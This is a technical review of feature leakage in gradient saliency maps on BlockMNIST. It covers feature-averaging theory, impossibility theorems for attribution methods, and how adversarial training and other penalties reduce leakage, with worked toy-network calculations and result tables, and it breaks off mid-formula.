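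This experiment is small but important because it connects the theorem to actual training. A network of finite width, trained for a finite time, produced the map that the theory predicts for an infinitely wide one. The evidence is a picture of the gradients for sample inputs, with no numerical measure of how equal the five coordinates were.

### What the theorem leaves open

Theorem 1 describes a classifier but does not prove that training reaches it. The link to training is Chizat and Bach's result, which applies to infinitely wide networks and assumes that gradient descent converges. The theorem does not cover how long convergence would take or what the map looks like when training stops early.

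The theorem also covers only fully connected networks with one hidden layer. The MLP that Shah and colleagues trained on BlockMNIST is fairly close to this, but ResNet18 is not, because it is deep and convolutional. A filter that recognises a digit anywhere could plausibly cause leakage in a different way, since it can respond in both blocks, but the theorem does not analyse that case.

The theorem offers a reason for the null block to be bright, but it also overstates how bright the block is in BlockMNIST. An exact tie would put about half of the top-ranked pixels in the null block, whereas the standard ResNet18's share appears to be below 40%.

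### How training arrives at averages

Research on why small perturbations fool neural networks fills part of the gap about training. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) studies gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on data that forms clusters whose centres are almost uncorrelated. It proves that gradient flow favours two-layer ReLU networks that classify new data well but are easy to fool, although robust networks exist for the same data. Like Shah and colleagues, Frei, Vardi and colleagues analysed the possible end points of training rather than its course. They used a known result that gradient flow on such networks approaches solutions satisfying the first-order conditions of a max-margin problem.

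Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that each neuron in a ReLU network learns the average of the cluster centres in one class. They expected neurons to learn individual centres instead if the network used a modified activation function called pReLU, with its parameter p set to 3 or more. If they are right, averaging depends partly on the activation function, not only on the data.

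Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved the conjecture about ReLU networks in a slightly different setting. Their data has k clusters in D dimensions. The cluster centres are at right angles to one another and have length √D. Each cluster belongs to the positive or the negative class, and the two classes have similar numbers of clusters. A data point is a cluster centre plus Gaussian noise. The network has two layers, but only the first is trained. The output weights are fixed, positive for half the neurons and negative for the other half.

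Their main theorem says that after enough steps of ordinary gradient descent, the following hold with high probability:

- The network classifies almost all new points correctly.
- The input weights of every positive neuron are close to λ(μ₁ + μ₂ + …)/D, where the μs are the centres of all the positive clusters and λ is a number common to all neurons. The negative neurons have the corresponding sum for the negative clusters.
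- Perturbations with a length of order √(D/k) bring accuracy close to zero, although another two-layer network for the same data withstands perturbations of length √D/3.

The proof shows how the averages arise. A data point changes a neuron's weights only if it switches that neuron on, and it then moves them towards the centre of its cluster (or away from it, for the opposite class). The initial weights are so small that the first update outweighs them. After that update, every positive training point switches on every positive neuron. The scores of all training points also stay nearly equal, so each point changes the weights by nearly the same amount. Each positive neuron's weights on all the positive centres therefore grow together, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. A neuron could specialise in one cluster only if points from the other clusters did not switch it on.

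Li and colleagues studied robustness, not saliency maps, but their theorem has a direct consequence for gradients. Suppose one positive cluster has images with a 1 on top, and another has images with a 1 at the bottom. An image from the first cluster activates all the positive neurons, and each of them has equal weight on both cluster centres. The gradient therefore shows a 1 in both places, which is feature leakage.

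Unlike Theorem 1, this result describes a finite network after a finite number of steps. This is an advantage because, as Li and colleagues point out, convergence to a max-margin solution can be extremely slow, with the remaining distance shrinking only as 1/log t after t steps. However, the result requires many conditions. The number of dimensions must grow at least as fast as k¹⁰ and the number of training points at least as fast as k⁷, and the learning rate and initial weights must be very small.

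### Does averaging appear outside the theorem's conditions?

In simulations, Li and colleagues found averaging well outside these conditions. Their baseline had 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions, far fewer than 10¹⁰ (ten billion). It used 1,000 training points, ten neurons and 100 training steps, and they measured the angle between each neuron's weights and each cluster centre. Averaging persisted when they used 50,000 training points, when they halved or doubled the signal strength relative to the noise, and when the longest centre was more than twice as long as the shortest.

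Li and colleagues did conclude that averaging occurs only when the learning rate and the scale of the initial weights are both small, after varying the first from 0.0001 to 0.01 and the second from 0.00001 to 0.001. Averaging may therefore not occur in the BlockMNIST networks, which Shah and colleagues usually trained with a learning rate of 0.1. Learning rates are not directly comparable between such different networks, but nobody has shown that the BlockMNIST networks trained in the regime that Li and colleagues analyse.

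In one of two kinds of experiment on real images, Li and colleagues used as data the internal representations of CIFAR-10 pictures from CLIP, a large existing model trained on images and their captions. Representations of pictures from different classes were nearly orthogonal, as the theory requires. The researchers merged the ten classes into two groups of five and trained a two-layer network with 1,000 hidden neurons, 500 for each group. The neurons mixed the features of the classes in their group. This is direct evidence of averaging, though the features were CLIP's representations, not pixels.

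In the other experiment, Li and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks on the images themselves. The two-label task was to tell odd digits from even ones on MNIST, and the first five classes from the last five on CIFAR-10. On both datasets, networks trained on the original ten labels were more robust to ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ perturbations than those trained on two. Li and colleagues plot these results without giving exact accuracies. The comparison fits the idea that coarse labels encourage averaging, but it measures only robustness. Ten labels could make a network more robust for other reasons, and they did not examine what its neurons respond to.

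### How far the result carries over to BlockMNIST

The theorem on feature averaging does not apply to either of Shah and colleagues' datasets, because it requires cluster centres at right angles. In the simplified block data, the centres come in opposite pairs, because an image with +1 in the first coordinate points in exactly the opposite direction to one with −1 there. In BlockMNIST, the centres overlap. All images with the digit on top have the same patch below it, so the average 0-on-top and 1-on-top images share many bright pixels. Li and colleagues tested centres that were not quite at right angles, but only up to a cosine of 0.009, which is still almost a right angle.

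On the simplified data, their formula still gives the averaged pair without bias from the table. The average of the positive centres points equally along coordinates 1 to 5, and the average of the negative centres points the opposite way. A network with one neuron for each average computes ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s), up to a constant factor, where s is the sum of the first five coordinates. Its map covers all five coordinates equally. The arguments about the largest margin and about the path of gradient descent therefore lead to the same kind of network.

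That agreement makes averaging a credible mechanism for feature leakage, but it is still an inference for BlockMNIST itself. Inspecting the first-layer weights of an MLP trained on BlockMNIST would test it directly. Individual neurons should have digit-shaped weights in both blocks if averaging is the cause. If each neuron has them in only one block, the leakage must come from separate detectors that stay on when their block holds no digit, as in the table's third design.

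## Is a highlighted null block an error, or the answer to a different question?

If standard networks do average their digit detectors over both blocks, they are sensitive to the null block, because a digit drawn there would activate the same neurons as a digit in the other block. Highlighting the null block is then partly justified, since the gradient does measure how the output responds to tiny changes there. But the gradient is a poor guide to how the output would respond to a whole digit in that block, and it does not pick out the part of the image that produced the prediction.

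### Drawing a signal in an empty place

We can quantify the defence using the two-neuron network from Theorem 1. The image e₁ has a signal of +1 in coordinate 1, coordinates 2 to 5 are empty, and the network gives it a score of 0.204. Shah and colleagues do not report the effect of editing this image, but we can calculate it from the weights given earlier.

Adding 1 to coordinate 2 raises the score to 0.306. Subtracting 1 from coordinate 2 instead makes the two neurons cancel, and the score drops to 0. An opposing signal in an empty coordinate therefore lowers the score exactly as much as erasing the real signal does.

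Blanking a coordinate means setting it to 0. Coordinate 2 is already 0, so blanking it changes nothing, while blanking coordinate 1 removes the whole score. The map has equal bars on both coordinates, which matches the effect of subtracting a signal but not of blanking.

The defence has a problem when we make the same edits to the network of separate detectors from the previous section. That network's map at e₁ is bright only at coordinate 1, and each of its detectors outputs the amount by which its signal exceeds 0.5.

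| Change to e₁ | Score of the averaging network | Score of the separate detectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.204 | 0.5 |
| Add 0.1 to coordinate 2 | 0.214 | 0.5 |
| Add 1 to coordinate 2 | 0.306 | 1 |
| Subtract 1 from coordinate 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Set coordinate 2 to 0 | 0.204 | 0.5 |
| Set coordinate 1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both networks, a second whole signal raises the score and an opposing one cancels it. The networks differ only in how they respond to small changes, because a separate detector stays off until its coordinate passes 0.5. A digit drawn in a dark area of the map could therefore still change the score.

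The same is probably true of the robust networks on BlockMNIST. They recognise digits in either block, yet their maps are dark on the null block. If brightness showed where a digit would affect the output, these maps would be wrong.

Adding a second signal also produces an image unlike any in the dataset, where every image has exactly one. An edit that stays within the dataset has to move the signal instead. Moving it from coordinate 1 to coordinate 2 leaves the score at 0.204, and moving it while reversing its sign gives −0.204. A map that scores each coordinate separately cannot represent either edit, because both change two coordinates together.

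### What the user of a map wants to know

Shah and colleagues concede that it seems natural in hindsight for gradients to reflect hypothetical changes to the null block. They object that people typically use the maps to learn which regions of an image mattered most to the prediction, and so will take a bright patch as evidence that it mattered.

The two readings call for different actions. Suppose an X-ray classifier's map highlights a watermark in the corner of a scan. The gradient's magnitude looks the same whether the classifier relies on the watermark or the corner is highlighted only because other scans show disease there. In the first case, the owner should retrain the classifier, but in the second it may be fine.

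This reply succeeds against assumption (A), which concerns relevance to the prediction, not sensitivity in general. It leaves open whether a careful reader could tell leakage from real use of the patch. Shah and colleagues describe what leaks into the null block as "digit-like features", which suggests that its shape might identify it as leakage, but they do not measure this. Comparing the null block's gradient with the average digit and with the patch would show which it resembles more.

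### Do other attribution methods avoid the problem?

On the simplified data, some methods single out coordinate 1. Gradient times input gives coordinates 2 to 5 a score of zero at e₁ because their values are zero. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline also scores them zero, and gives coordinate 1 the full 0.204. Occlusion singles out coordinate 1 too, as the blanking results in the table show.

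For Integrated Gradients, this success depends on the baseline. If the baseline is instead an image from the opposite class, with −1 in coordinate 2, then coordinates 1 and 2 each receive 0.204, which add up to the 0.408 difference between the two images' scores. Coordinate 2 receives attribution even though it is empty in the image being explained, because it held evidence for the other class in the baseline.

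BlockMNIST removes the advantage of a zero baseline, because its null block contains white lines. Shah and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and occlusion. They ran SmoothGrad at three noise levels and occlusion with patches of size 5 and 10. The maps showed the following:

| Training | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, on BlockMNIST | All five methods highlight both blocks | All five highlight the null block, and LRP sometimes highlights nothing else |
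| Standard, on BlockMNIST-Top | All five highlight only the digit | Four highlight only the digit, but LRP also highlights the patch |
| Robust, on BlockMNIST | All five highlight only the digit | Four highlight only the digit, but LRP still highlights the patch |

LRP's failure on ResNet18 must have a cause besides feature leakage. In BlockMNIST-Top, no image has a digit in the bottom block, so no digit features can leak into it. LRP gives clean maps for the MLP on the same dataset, which points to a problem in how LRP handles ResNet18. Shah and colleagues call the result surprising and do not explain it.

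The other four methods behave much like the plain gradient. Their maps become clean when the digit's position is fixed or when the network is robust, so the cause is probably what standard networks learn rather than one faulty formula. But the evidence for these methods is only example maps, and the null-block score that compares standard and robust networks covers only plain gradients. Some of the four could highlight the null block much less than others, and the example maps might not make that obvious.

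A better baseline can make Integrated Gradients address the user's question more directly. Yang and colleagues start the path at an image that contains an unwanted artifact and end it at a cleaned copy, so the scores add up to the change in output from removing the artifact. They use this method on a network's internal layers to choose which one to edit. On BlockMNIST pixels, the same method would compare an image with and without its patch. The total would show whether the patch as a whole affects the output, though individual patch pixels could still receive large scores that cancel.

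### Why does occlusion highlight a block whose removal changes nothing?

Occlusion gives the most puzzling result of the five methods because it uses no gradient. It highlights the null block, even though zeroing that whole block changes very few predictions.

This may be partly because the zeroing check recorded only the winning class. If blanking part of the patch cuts the correct class's lead from 20 logits to 10, that class's probability stays above 0.9999, but an occlusion map of the logits shows a large effect.

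The size of the blanked area matters too. A patch 10 pixels wide covers about 13% of a block, and one 5 pixels wide covers about 3%. Removing part of the square can have an effect that removing all of it does not, as the classifier from the discussion of suppressor variables shows. It computes stroke − ring − corner in each block and adds the results. For an image with a 1 on top and the patch below, the score is 1, and these edits change it as follows:

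- Blanking the patch's stroke pixel lowers the score to 0.
- Blanking the patch's corner pixel raises it to 2.
- Blanking the whole patch leaves it at 1.

Pixel-by-pixel occlusion therefore makes two patch pixels as bright as the digit's stroke. Integrated Gradients from a black baseline gives those pixels values of +1 and −1, which add up to zero but are just as bright as the stroke in a map of magnitudes.

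If this is what happens in the trained networks, the occlusion maps are correct about small parts of the patch, because the networks would respond to fragments of it. Perhaps a broken square looks more like a digit than a complete one does. That would weaken the claim that predictions depend only on the digit, and it would make "leakage" a misleading name for the occlusion result. Alternatively, the scores on the patch might be small and only look large because of how the images were scaled. Shah and colleagues give neither the size of the occlusion scores nor the logits from the zeroing check, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

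### Could the logits themselves be at fault?

The softmax objection from Srinivas and Fleuret goes further than the three-pixel example. Adding the same function to every logit can make the logit maps show anything. Let c be any picture, and let g(x) be 1,000 times the dot product of x and c. Adding g to every logit makes every logit map look like c, whatever the classifier has learned.

The gradient of the loss is immune to this trick. For the correct class i, the usual cross-entropy loss has the gradient

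∇ℓᵢ = −∇fᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ,

where fⱼ is the logit of class j and pⱼ is its probability. Adding ∇g to every logit gradient contributes −∇g from the first term and +∇g from the second, because the probabilities sum to 1. With two classes, the formula simplifies to

∇ℓ₁ = −(1 − p₁)(∇f₁ − ∇f₂).

The loss gradient thus ranks pixels by their effect on the difference between the two logits, which is what decides the prediction.

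BlockMNIST's standard maps show logit gradients, so a function shared by both logits could in principle have brightened the null block. Several results make this unlikely to be the main cause. The leakage in Theorem 1 appears in the loss gradient, so it is part of the decision itself. A shared function would also have to affect the null block when the digit moves but not when the digit is always on top, and the softmax argument gives no reason to expect that. The loss-gradient results from Shah and colleagues also suggest that a shared function is not the main cause, but they cover only ordinary photographs. Anyone with the trained BlockMNIST networks could test this directly by mapping the gradient of f₁ − f₂.

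Loss gradients can change sharply even when the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small, rapid ripple, ε·sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss moves by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. They also note that the loss gradient is close to zero for very confident predictions, so noise can easily swamp it. In the two-class formula, the factor 1 − p₁ shrinks every pixel's value by the same proportion, which preserves the ranking if there is no added noise.

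In their account, logit gradients are the answer to yet another question, which is how to make an image more typical of a class. The gradient of the logit fᵢ shows those changes if we treat exp(fᵢ) as an unnormalised probability density for images of class i. They conclude that practitioners should avoid using logit gradients to explain classifiers where possible, and that pixel-removal tests should record probabilities or accuracy instead of logits. The same applies to occlusion, because a function added to every logit can produce a bright occlusion map without changing the probabilities.

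### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Integrated Gradients handled the simplified data well, so it may look like the natural replacement for the plain gradient. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that methods of its kind have a serious limitation. Their main theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- *Completeness.* The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its average output over the baseline.
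- *Linearity.* If the model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the scores and wants to infer how the output responds when one feature changes by up to some distance δ, for example whether it responds at all. Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a statistical test between two claims. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the first claim is true, that the test accepts it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models for which the second claim is true, that the test rejects the first. Tossing a coin and ignoring the scores gives a sum of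 1, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no test based on complete and linear scores can give a higher one.

A model with one feature is enough to see why. Let the feature's value be 1 and the baseline 0. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever f does elsewhere. Consider three models that all start from f(0) = 0:

- Model A falls to −0.2 when the feature reaches 0.8, then rises with slope 1 and passes through 0 at 1.
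- Model B is A upside down, so it passes through 0 at 1 with slope −1.
- Model C rises to 5 when the feature reaches 0.8, then stays flat.

The feature scores 0 in both A and B, though a small increase in it raises A's output and lowers B's. It scores 5 in C, though small changes to it have no effect. The general proof likewise keeps the model's behaviour near the image fixed and changes the function farther from the image to give the score any desired value.

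This requires a class of models rich enough to allow such bends, which ReLU networks of moderate size are, and a baseline that puts some weight outside the range of changes the user is asking about. A pixel that equals its baseline value, such as the empty coordinate 2 with a zero baseline, breaks the second assumption. But Integrated Gradients then gives that pixel a score of zero for every possible model, which is no more informative.

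In the two-neuron network, the gradient correctly shows that coordinate 2 can affect the output, but wrongly suggests that it contributed to this score. Integrated Gradients correctly gives coordinate 2 no share of the score, but a user could wrongly conclude from this that the output is insensitive to coordinate 2.

### Does this happen with trained networks?

The theorem is about the worst case, and training might never produce models like A, B and C. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also studied average cases. For functions of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they proved that a complete and linear score at x = 1 differs in sign from the slope at least a quarter of the time, under a mild condition on the baseline.

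They then tested convolutional networks on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and sampled 20 test images, with ten pixels from each. They varied one pixel at a time by up to 10% of its range in either direction, and checked whether its score predicted the direction of the network's response and whether that response was unusually large. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. The plain gradient also did little better than guessing on these image datasets, although it sometimes did much better on tabular data with a few features.

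This experiment counts against the counterfactual defence. If the gradient cannot predict the effect of a 10% change in one pixel, it is unlikely to predict the effect of drawing a digit. However, a single pixel barely affects most image classifiers, and when Bilodeau and colleagues tried very small changes, limited numerical precision sometimes left the computed output unchanged. A test that changed whole regions would be closer to the BlockMNIST question and might give a different result.

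### Which uses of the gradient survive?

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can perfectly separate models that respond to a sufficiently small change in a feature from those that respond much less, while SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail at the same task. For linear models, the gradient is also exact for changes of any size.

How small a change must be for the gradient to be accurate depends on the model. No single distance δ works for every differentiable model, because the function Kt² has zero slope at t = 0 but changes by Kδ² within a distance δ, and K can be arbitrarily large. For the separate detectors in the table above, the gradient on coordinate 2 is right for changes of up to 0.5 and wrong beyond that.

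For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend making the changes and running the model. They prove that this works if the output cannot change faster than some known rate L. For one feature, n random trials within a distance δ never give a false positive, and they detect a response of size ε with probability at least 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for a probability of at least 92%. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and their example with ten watermark pixels needs about 20,000. On BlockMNIST, an experimenter can avoid most of these trials by blanking a block or drawing a digit in it as a single change.

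Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a stricter conclusion about gradients. They start with all the models a user considers possible and keep those that match the observed prediction. An explanation is informative if it narrows this set enough to lower its Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a set of functions can fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, because the function can still take almost any value a short distance from the input. It becomes informative if the user also knows that the model has small gradients and low curvature, or if the developer guarantees that the explanation holds throughout a neighbourhood of the input.

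This fits the contrast between standard and robust networks, and Günther and colleagues point out the connection with the clearer gradients of robust image classifiers. But their theory is about tabular data, and they leave its implications for images to future work. It also measures what a gradient reveals about the whole function, whereas BlockMNIST tests only whether a gradient shows which half of an image matters. A gradient could show that while revealing little about the rest of the function.

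### Scoring groups of pixels

Some of the difficulty comes from scoring each pixel separately. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that when the features include one correlated group, single-feature scores can fail even for very simple functions, while group scores can succeed. In the stroke-and-corner classifier, the patch's pixels score +1 and −1 separately but 0 as a group, while the digit scores 1. The group scores agree with the zeroing check, but they don't show that the classifier depends on the corner pixel, so a user who wants to know about fragments of the patch still needs scores for smaller units.

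*Sum-of-Parts* criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for giving no clear way forward. This is a little unfair because they propose direct testing, though they do not offer a new attribution method.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies another problem with correlated features. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Neighbouring pixels in a pen stroke are often nearly interchangeable in this way, so their exact order in a map may mean little. This weakens any strict pixel-by-pixel reading of assumption (A), but it does not justify highlighting null blocks in BlockMNIST, because a digit and a fixed patch are not interchangeable sources of information about the label.

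*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) questions the properties that the impossibility theorems assume. It rejects completeness as too restrictive but keeps linearity, and it builds scores for complicated models from scores for indicator functions, which are very simple models where the right explanation is clear. Sarpong and Commey point out that every attribution method rests on assumptions, which is a good reason not to call the gradient wrong without saying which question it is meant to answer. But when a user asks which half of a BlockMNIST image determines its label, the right answer is known, and the maps of standard networks obscure it.

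## Can training remove the leakage?

Adversarial training largely removes feature leakage, both on the simplified block data and on BlockMNIST. Nobody has proved why, and the only precise conjecture is wrong as stated. Newer methods cut a leakage score on BlockMNIST by roughly a third, but that score can fall even when the network still relies on the same features. All of these methods also change the network, so the cleaner map describes a different model from the original.

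### Why an averaging network fails under attack

Shah and colleagues trained the robust network on the ten-coordinate block data against an adversary that could change every coordinate by up to 0.35. The network's gradient highlighted only the signal coordinate.

This training would rule out the averaging network, whose weights were given earlier. The network classifies an image by the sum of coordinates 1 to 5, which is 1 for the image e₁. An adversary with budget ε can lower each of these coordinates by ε, which reduces the sum to 1 − 5ε. Any budget above 0.2 makes the sum negative and flips the label, and at 0.35 the sum is −0.75.

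Sensitivity to empty coordinates does no harm on clean images, but it lets an adversary change the output through five coordinates instead of one. Separate detectors with negative biases avoid this because each one stays off until its coordinate passes a threshold, so changes that keep the empty coordinates below that threshold have no effect.

No network can withstand a budget of 0.5 on this data. The image with +1 in coordinate 1 and the image with −1 in coordinate 2 have opposite labels, but the adversary can turn both into (0.5, −0.5, 0, …).

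### Conjecture 1 and Lemma 1

Shah and colleagues tried to extend their theory to adversarial training. They needed the max-margin classifier for attacked data, which maximizes the smallest score over all images and all allowed perturbations. They could not compute it even for the noise-free data with single-number blocks, so they proposed a candidate.

With ten coordinates, the candidate has ten neurons, each making up a tenth of the network. Every one of coordinates 1 to 5 has its own pair:

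- The positive neuron has output weight 0.707, input weight 0.671 on that coordinate only, and bias −0.224.
- The negative neuron has output weight −0.707, input weight −0.671 on that coordinate only, and bias −0.224.

The input weight is three times the size of the bias, so a neuron switches on only when its coordinate passes 1/3 in that neuron's direction. At e₁, the positive neuron for coordinate 1 receives 0.671 − 0.224 = 0.447. The other nine neurons receive a negative input and stay off.

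By Lemma 1, this classifier's loss gradient is nonzero only at the signal coordinate for every image in the dataset, because the one active neuron has weight on that coordinate alone. Conjecture 1, which is unproved, is that the classifier is a max-margin classifier for adversarial training when the ℓ∞ budget is "close to 0.5". Lemma 1 therefore describes the map of one particular network and does not show that adversarial training produces that network.

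The link between adversarial training and the max-margin classifier is also weaker than in the standard case. It assumes that the adversary always finds the worst perturbation, and Shah and colleagues support the link by citing a personal communication from Lénaïc Chizat.

Separate detectors with thresholds have some experimental support. In adversarially trained networks with 50,000 neurons, the neurons with large output weights were those whose input weights lay mostly on a single coordinate, and most biases were negative. These results don't establish whether the thresholds are at 1/3.

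### Checking the conjecture by arithmetic

We can test the candidate by attacking it. Shah and colleagues do not report this calculation, but it needs only the weights above.

The worst attack on e₁ lowers coordinate 1 to 1 − ε and pushes each of coordinates 2 to 5 down to −ε. The positive neuron for coordinate 1 then contributes an amount proportional to 3(1 − ε) − 1, or 2 − 3ε. Once ε exceeds 1/3, the negative neurons for the four empty coordinates switch on, and each subtracts 3ε − 1. The worst-case score is therefore proportional to

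2 − 3ε − 4·max(0, 3ε − 1).

At ε = 0.35 this is 0.75, so the candidate withstands the attack used in the experiment. At 0.4 it is zero, and above 0.4 it is negative, so the adversary can make the network misclassify every image. The candidate cannot be the max-margin classifier for budgets close to 0.5, because other networks still classify every attacked image correctly at those budgets.

One such network has the same structure but a threshold equal to the budget ε. Its worst-case score is proportional to 1 − 2ε, which is positive for every ε below 0.5. The table gives the worst-case scores for ten coordinates, with all neurons of length 1.

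| Budget ε | Averaged pair with bias | Conjectured classifier | Separate detectors with threshold ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.027 | 0.040 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 0.35 | −0.153 | 0.012 | 0.014 |
| 0.4 | −0.204 | 0 | 0.009 |
| 0.45 | −0.230 | −0.012 | 0.005 |

Among separate detectors with negative biases, a threshold of 1/3 is best only when the budget is also 1/3. Even at 0.35, moving the threshold to the budget raises the worst-case score by about 19%.

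The error is mainly in the numbers. The argument for Lemma 1 works for any threshold between 0 and 1, so the corrected network has the same clean map. It remains open whether this network is the max-margin classifier.

The table also suggests that a small budget is not enough. At 0.1, the averaging network still has by far the highest worst-case score of the three, so weak adversarial training would do little to discourage averaging.

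### Robustness off the data manifold

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a more general explanation of why the gradients of robust networks tend to look like the object in the picture. The explanation relies on the data manifold, the thin surface that realistic images occupy within the space of all possible pixel values. Thickening a pen stroke moves an image along that surface, while adding static moves it off.

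They call a model relatively robust off the manifold if its output responds little to the part of random noise that points away from the surface. The measure is a ratio:

ρ = average of (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ÷ average of (f(x + u) − f(x))²

Here u is random noise and u_off is its component perpendicular to the surface at x. A small ρ means the output responds mostly to changes along the surface.

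They prove in Theorem 1 that, for vanishingly small Gaussian noise, this robustness is equivalent to the gradient lying close to the surface. This is because a tiny change u alters the output by about the gradient times u, so the average squared response is proportional to the gradient's squared length. The ratio ρ is then the share of that squared length that comes from the gradient's component off the surface.

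If we let the signal's strength in the block data vary a little, coordinate 1 is the only direction along the surface at e₁. The averaging network's gradient has five equal components, four of which point off the surface, so ρ is 0.8. For separate detectors with a negative bias, ρ is 0.

The theorem equates the two properties for small noise, so it cannot explain why robust training leads to either of them. Srinivas and colleagues give a separate argument for that. Robust training discourages sensitivity equally in every direction, but the classification loss is measured on real images, so it rewards sensitivity only along directions in which those images differ. Sensitivity should therefore remain along the surface and fade elsewhere.

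They tested this hypothesis on networks from three kinds of robust training: adversarial training with PGD, a penalty on the size of the input gradient, and randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's outputs over noisy copies of an image. All three kinds of network were relatively robust off the manifold. The researchers also compared the classifiers' gradients with those of generative models, which learn what realistic images look like. The more robust a classifier was off the manifold, the more closely its gradients tended to resemble those of the generative models. This is a correlation, and a gradient that looks like a realistic image does not necessarily show what the prediction depends on.

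Srinivas and colleagues distinguish three regimes, weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, according to how robust a model is along the surface and off it. They report that the regimes differ in both accuracy and gradient quality. Bayes-aligned robustness is named after the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible classifier for someone who knows exactly how the data are generated. The block data show how such regimes could arise. Below a budget of 0.2, an averaging network can still classify attacked images correctly. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the network needs thresholds to do so, and from 0.5 upwards it must misclassify some of them.

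### What does this predict for BlockMNIST?

Srinivas and colleagues split each image into a signal, the smallest set of pixels whose removal leaves nothing informative about the label, and a distractor, which is the rest. They show in Theorem 2 that the gradients of a Bayes optimal classifier have no distractor component. In BlockMNIST, the digit is the signal and the null block is part of the distractor, so this classifier's saliency map is dark on the null block. An adequately robust network should come close to this, as Shah and colleagues' robust networks did, while a weakly robust one should still leak.

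Real data don't determine how to classify points off the surface, so for their theorem Srinivas and colleagues must extend the data distribution there to give the ideal classifier a gradient. BlockMNIST is also an unusually clean case because it has a distractor in their sense. They note that many datasets, including plain MNIST, have none, and that when a dataset has many varied classes, the backgrounds usually carry some information about the label.

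This account fits BlockMNIST better than the simplified block data do. BlockMNIST has two positions for the digit, so the matching block data have two relevant coordinates. Under an ℓ∞ attack, the averaged pair's worst-case score is 0.289(1 − 2ε), while separate detectors with negative biases reach at most 0.125(1 − 2ε). Averaging therefore scores higher at every attack budget ε below 0.5. On this version of the data, adversarial training would not favor removing the leakage, and Conjecture 1 fails outright.

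The mismatch comes from the geometry of the classes. With two coordinates, the image (1, 0) is closer to (0, −1) than to (−1, 0), so the smallest change that reaches the other class alters the empty position too. A robust classifier must therefore depend on both coordinates. In BlockMNIST, the smallest change that moves an image with a 1 on top to the other class is to redraw the 1 as a 0 in the same place and leave the null block unchanged. Moving the digit would mean redrawing both blocks. Sensitivity to the null block then makes the classifier easier to attack without helping to separate the classes, so robust training should suppress it.

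Shah and colleagues leave the question of how adversarial training mitigates leakage to future work. A direct test would be to train BlockMNIST networks with increasing perturbation budgets and record the budget at which the saliency maps stop highlighting the null block.

### A score for leakage

Part of such a test already exists. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, compared several kinds of training on BlockMNIST. They used Integrated Gradients instead of the plain gradient. Their leakage score is

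the average over images of ‖x_null × ∫₀¹ ∂f(α·x_null)/∂x_null dα‖₂,

where x_null holds the pixel values of the null block. In words, they compute the Integrated Gradients value of each null-block pixel from a black baseline, square the values, add them up and take the square root. A score of zero means that no pixel in the null block receives any attribution.

| Training | Leakage score | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack |
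|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.657 | 99.12% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack (FGSM) | 3.324 | 99.02% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 2.313 | 98.97% | 28.05% |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 3.461 | 94.56% | 21.14% |
| Penalty on curvature | 4.258 | 98.48% | 0.00% |
| Yang and colleagues' own penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% | 29.36% |

PGD training lowered the score by 37% and reduced accuracy by only 0.15 percentage points. Training against the weaker one-step attack barely lowered it. The network trained that way also had no resistance to the ℓ∞ attack, which fits the prediction that leakage persists when robustness is weak.

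The results for the input-gradient penalty are harder to reconcile with the manifold account. Srinivas and colleagues found that such penalties make networks robust off the manifold, yet here the penalty cut the leakage score by only 5%, even though it made the network considerably more resistant to attack. Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness is not enough to suppress leakage. The manifold account could still hold, because the penalized network was less robust than the PGD-trained one, withstanding 83.46% of ℓ₂ attacks compared with 92.75%.

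The score itself is also open to doubt. Halving every logit halves the score without changing any predicted class, though dividing the score by the same quantity for the digit's block would correct this. The score also ignores black pixels, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel value, so a digit-shaped trace in the gaps between the patch's lines would not count. Nor does the score distinguish leakage from cancellation. In the stroke-and-corner classifier described earlier, two patch pixels get values of +1 and −1, so the patch scores 1.41 even though removing it changes nothing.

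Yang and colleagues' own penalty has a related weakness. It discourages large values of

‖Σᵢ pᵢ∇fᵢ‖,

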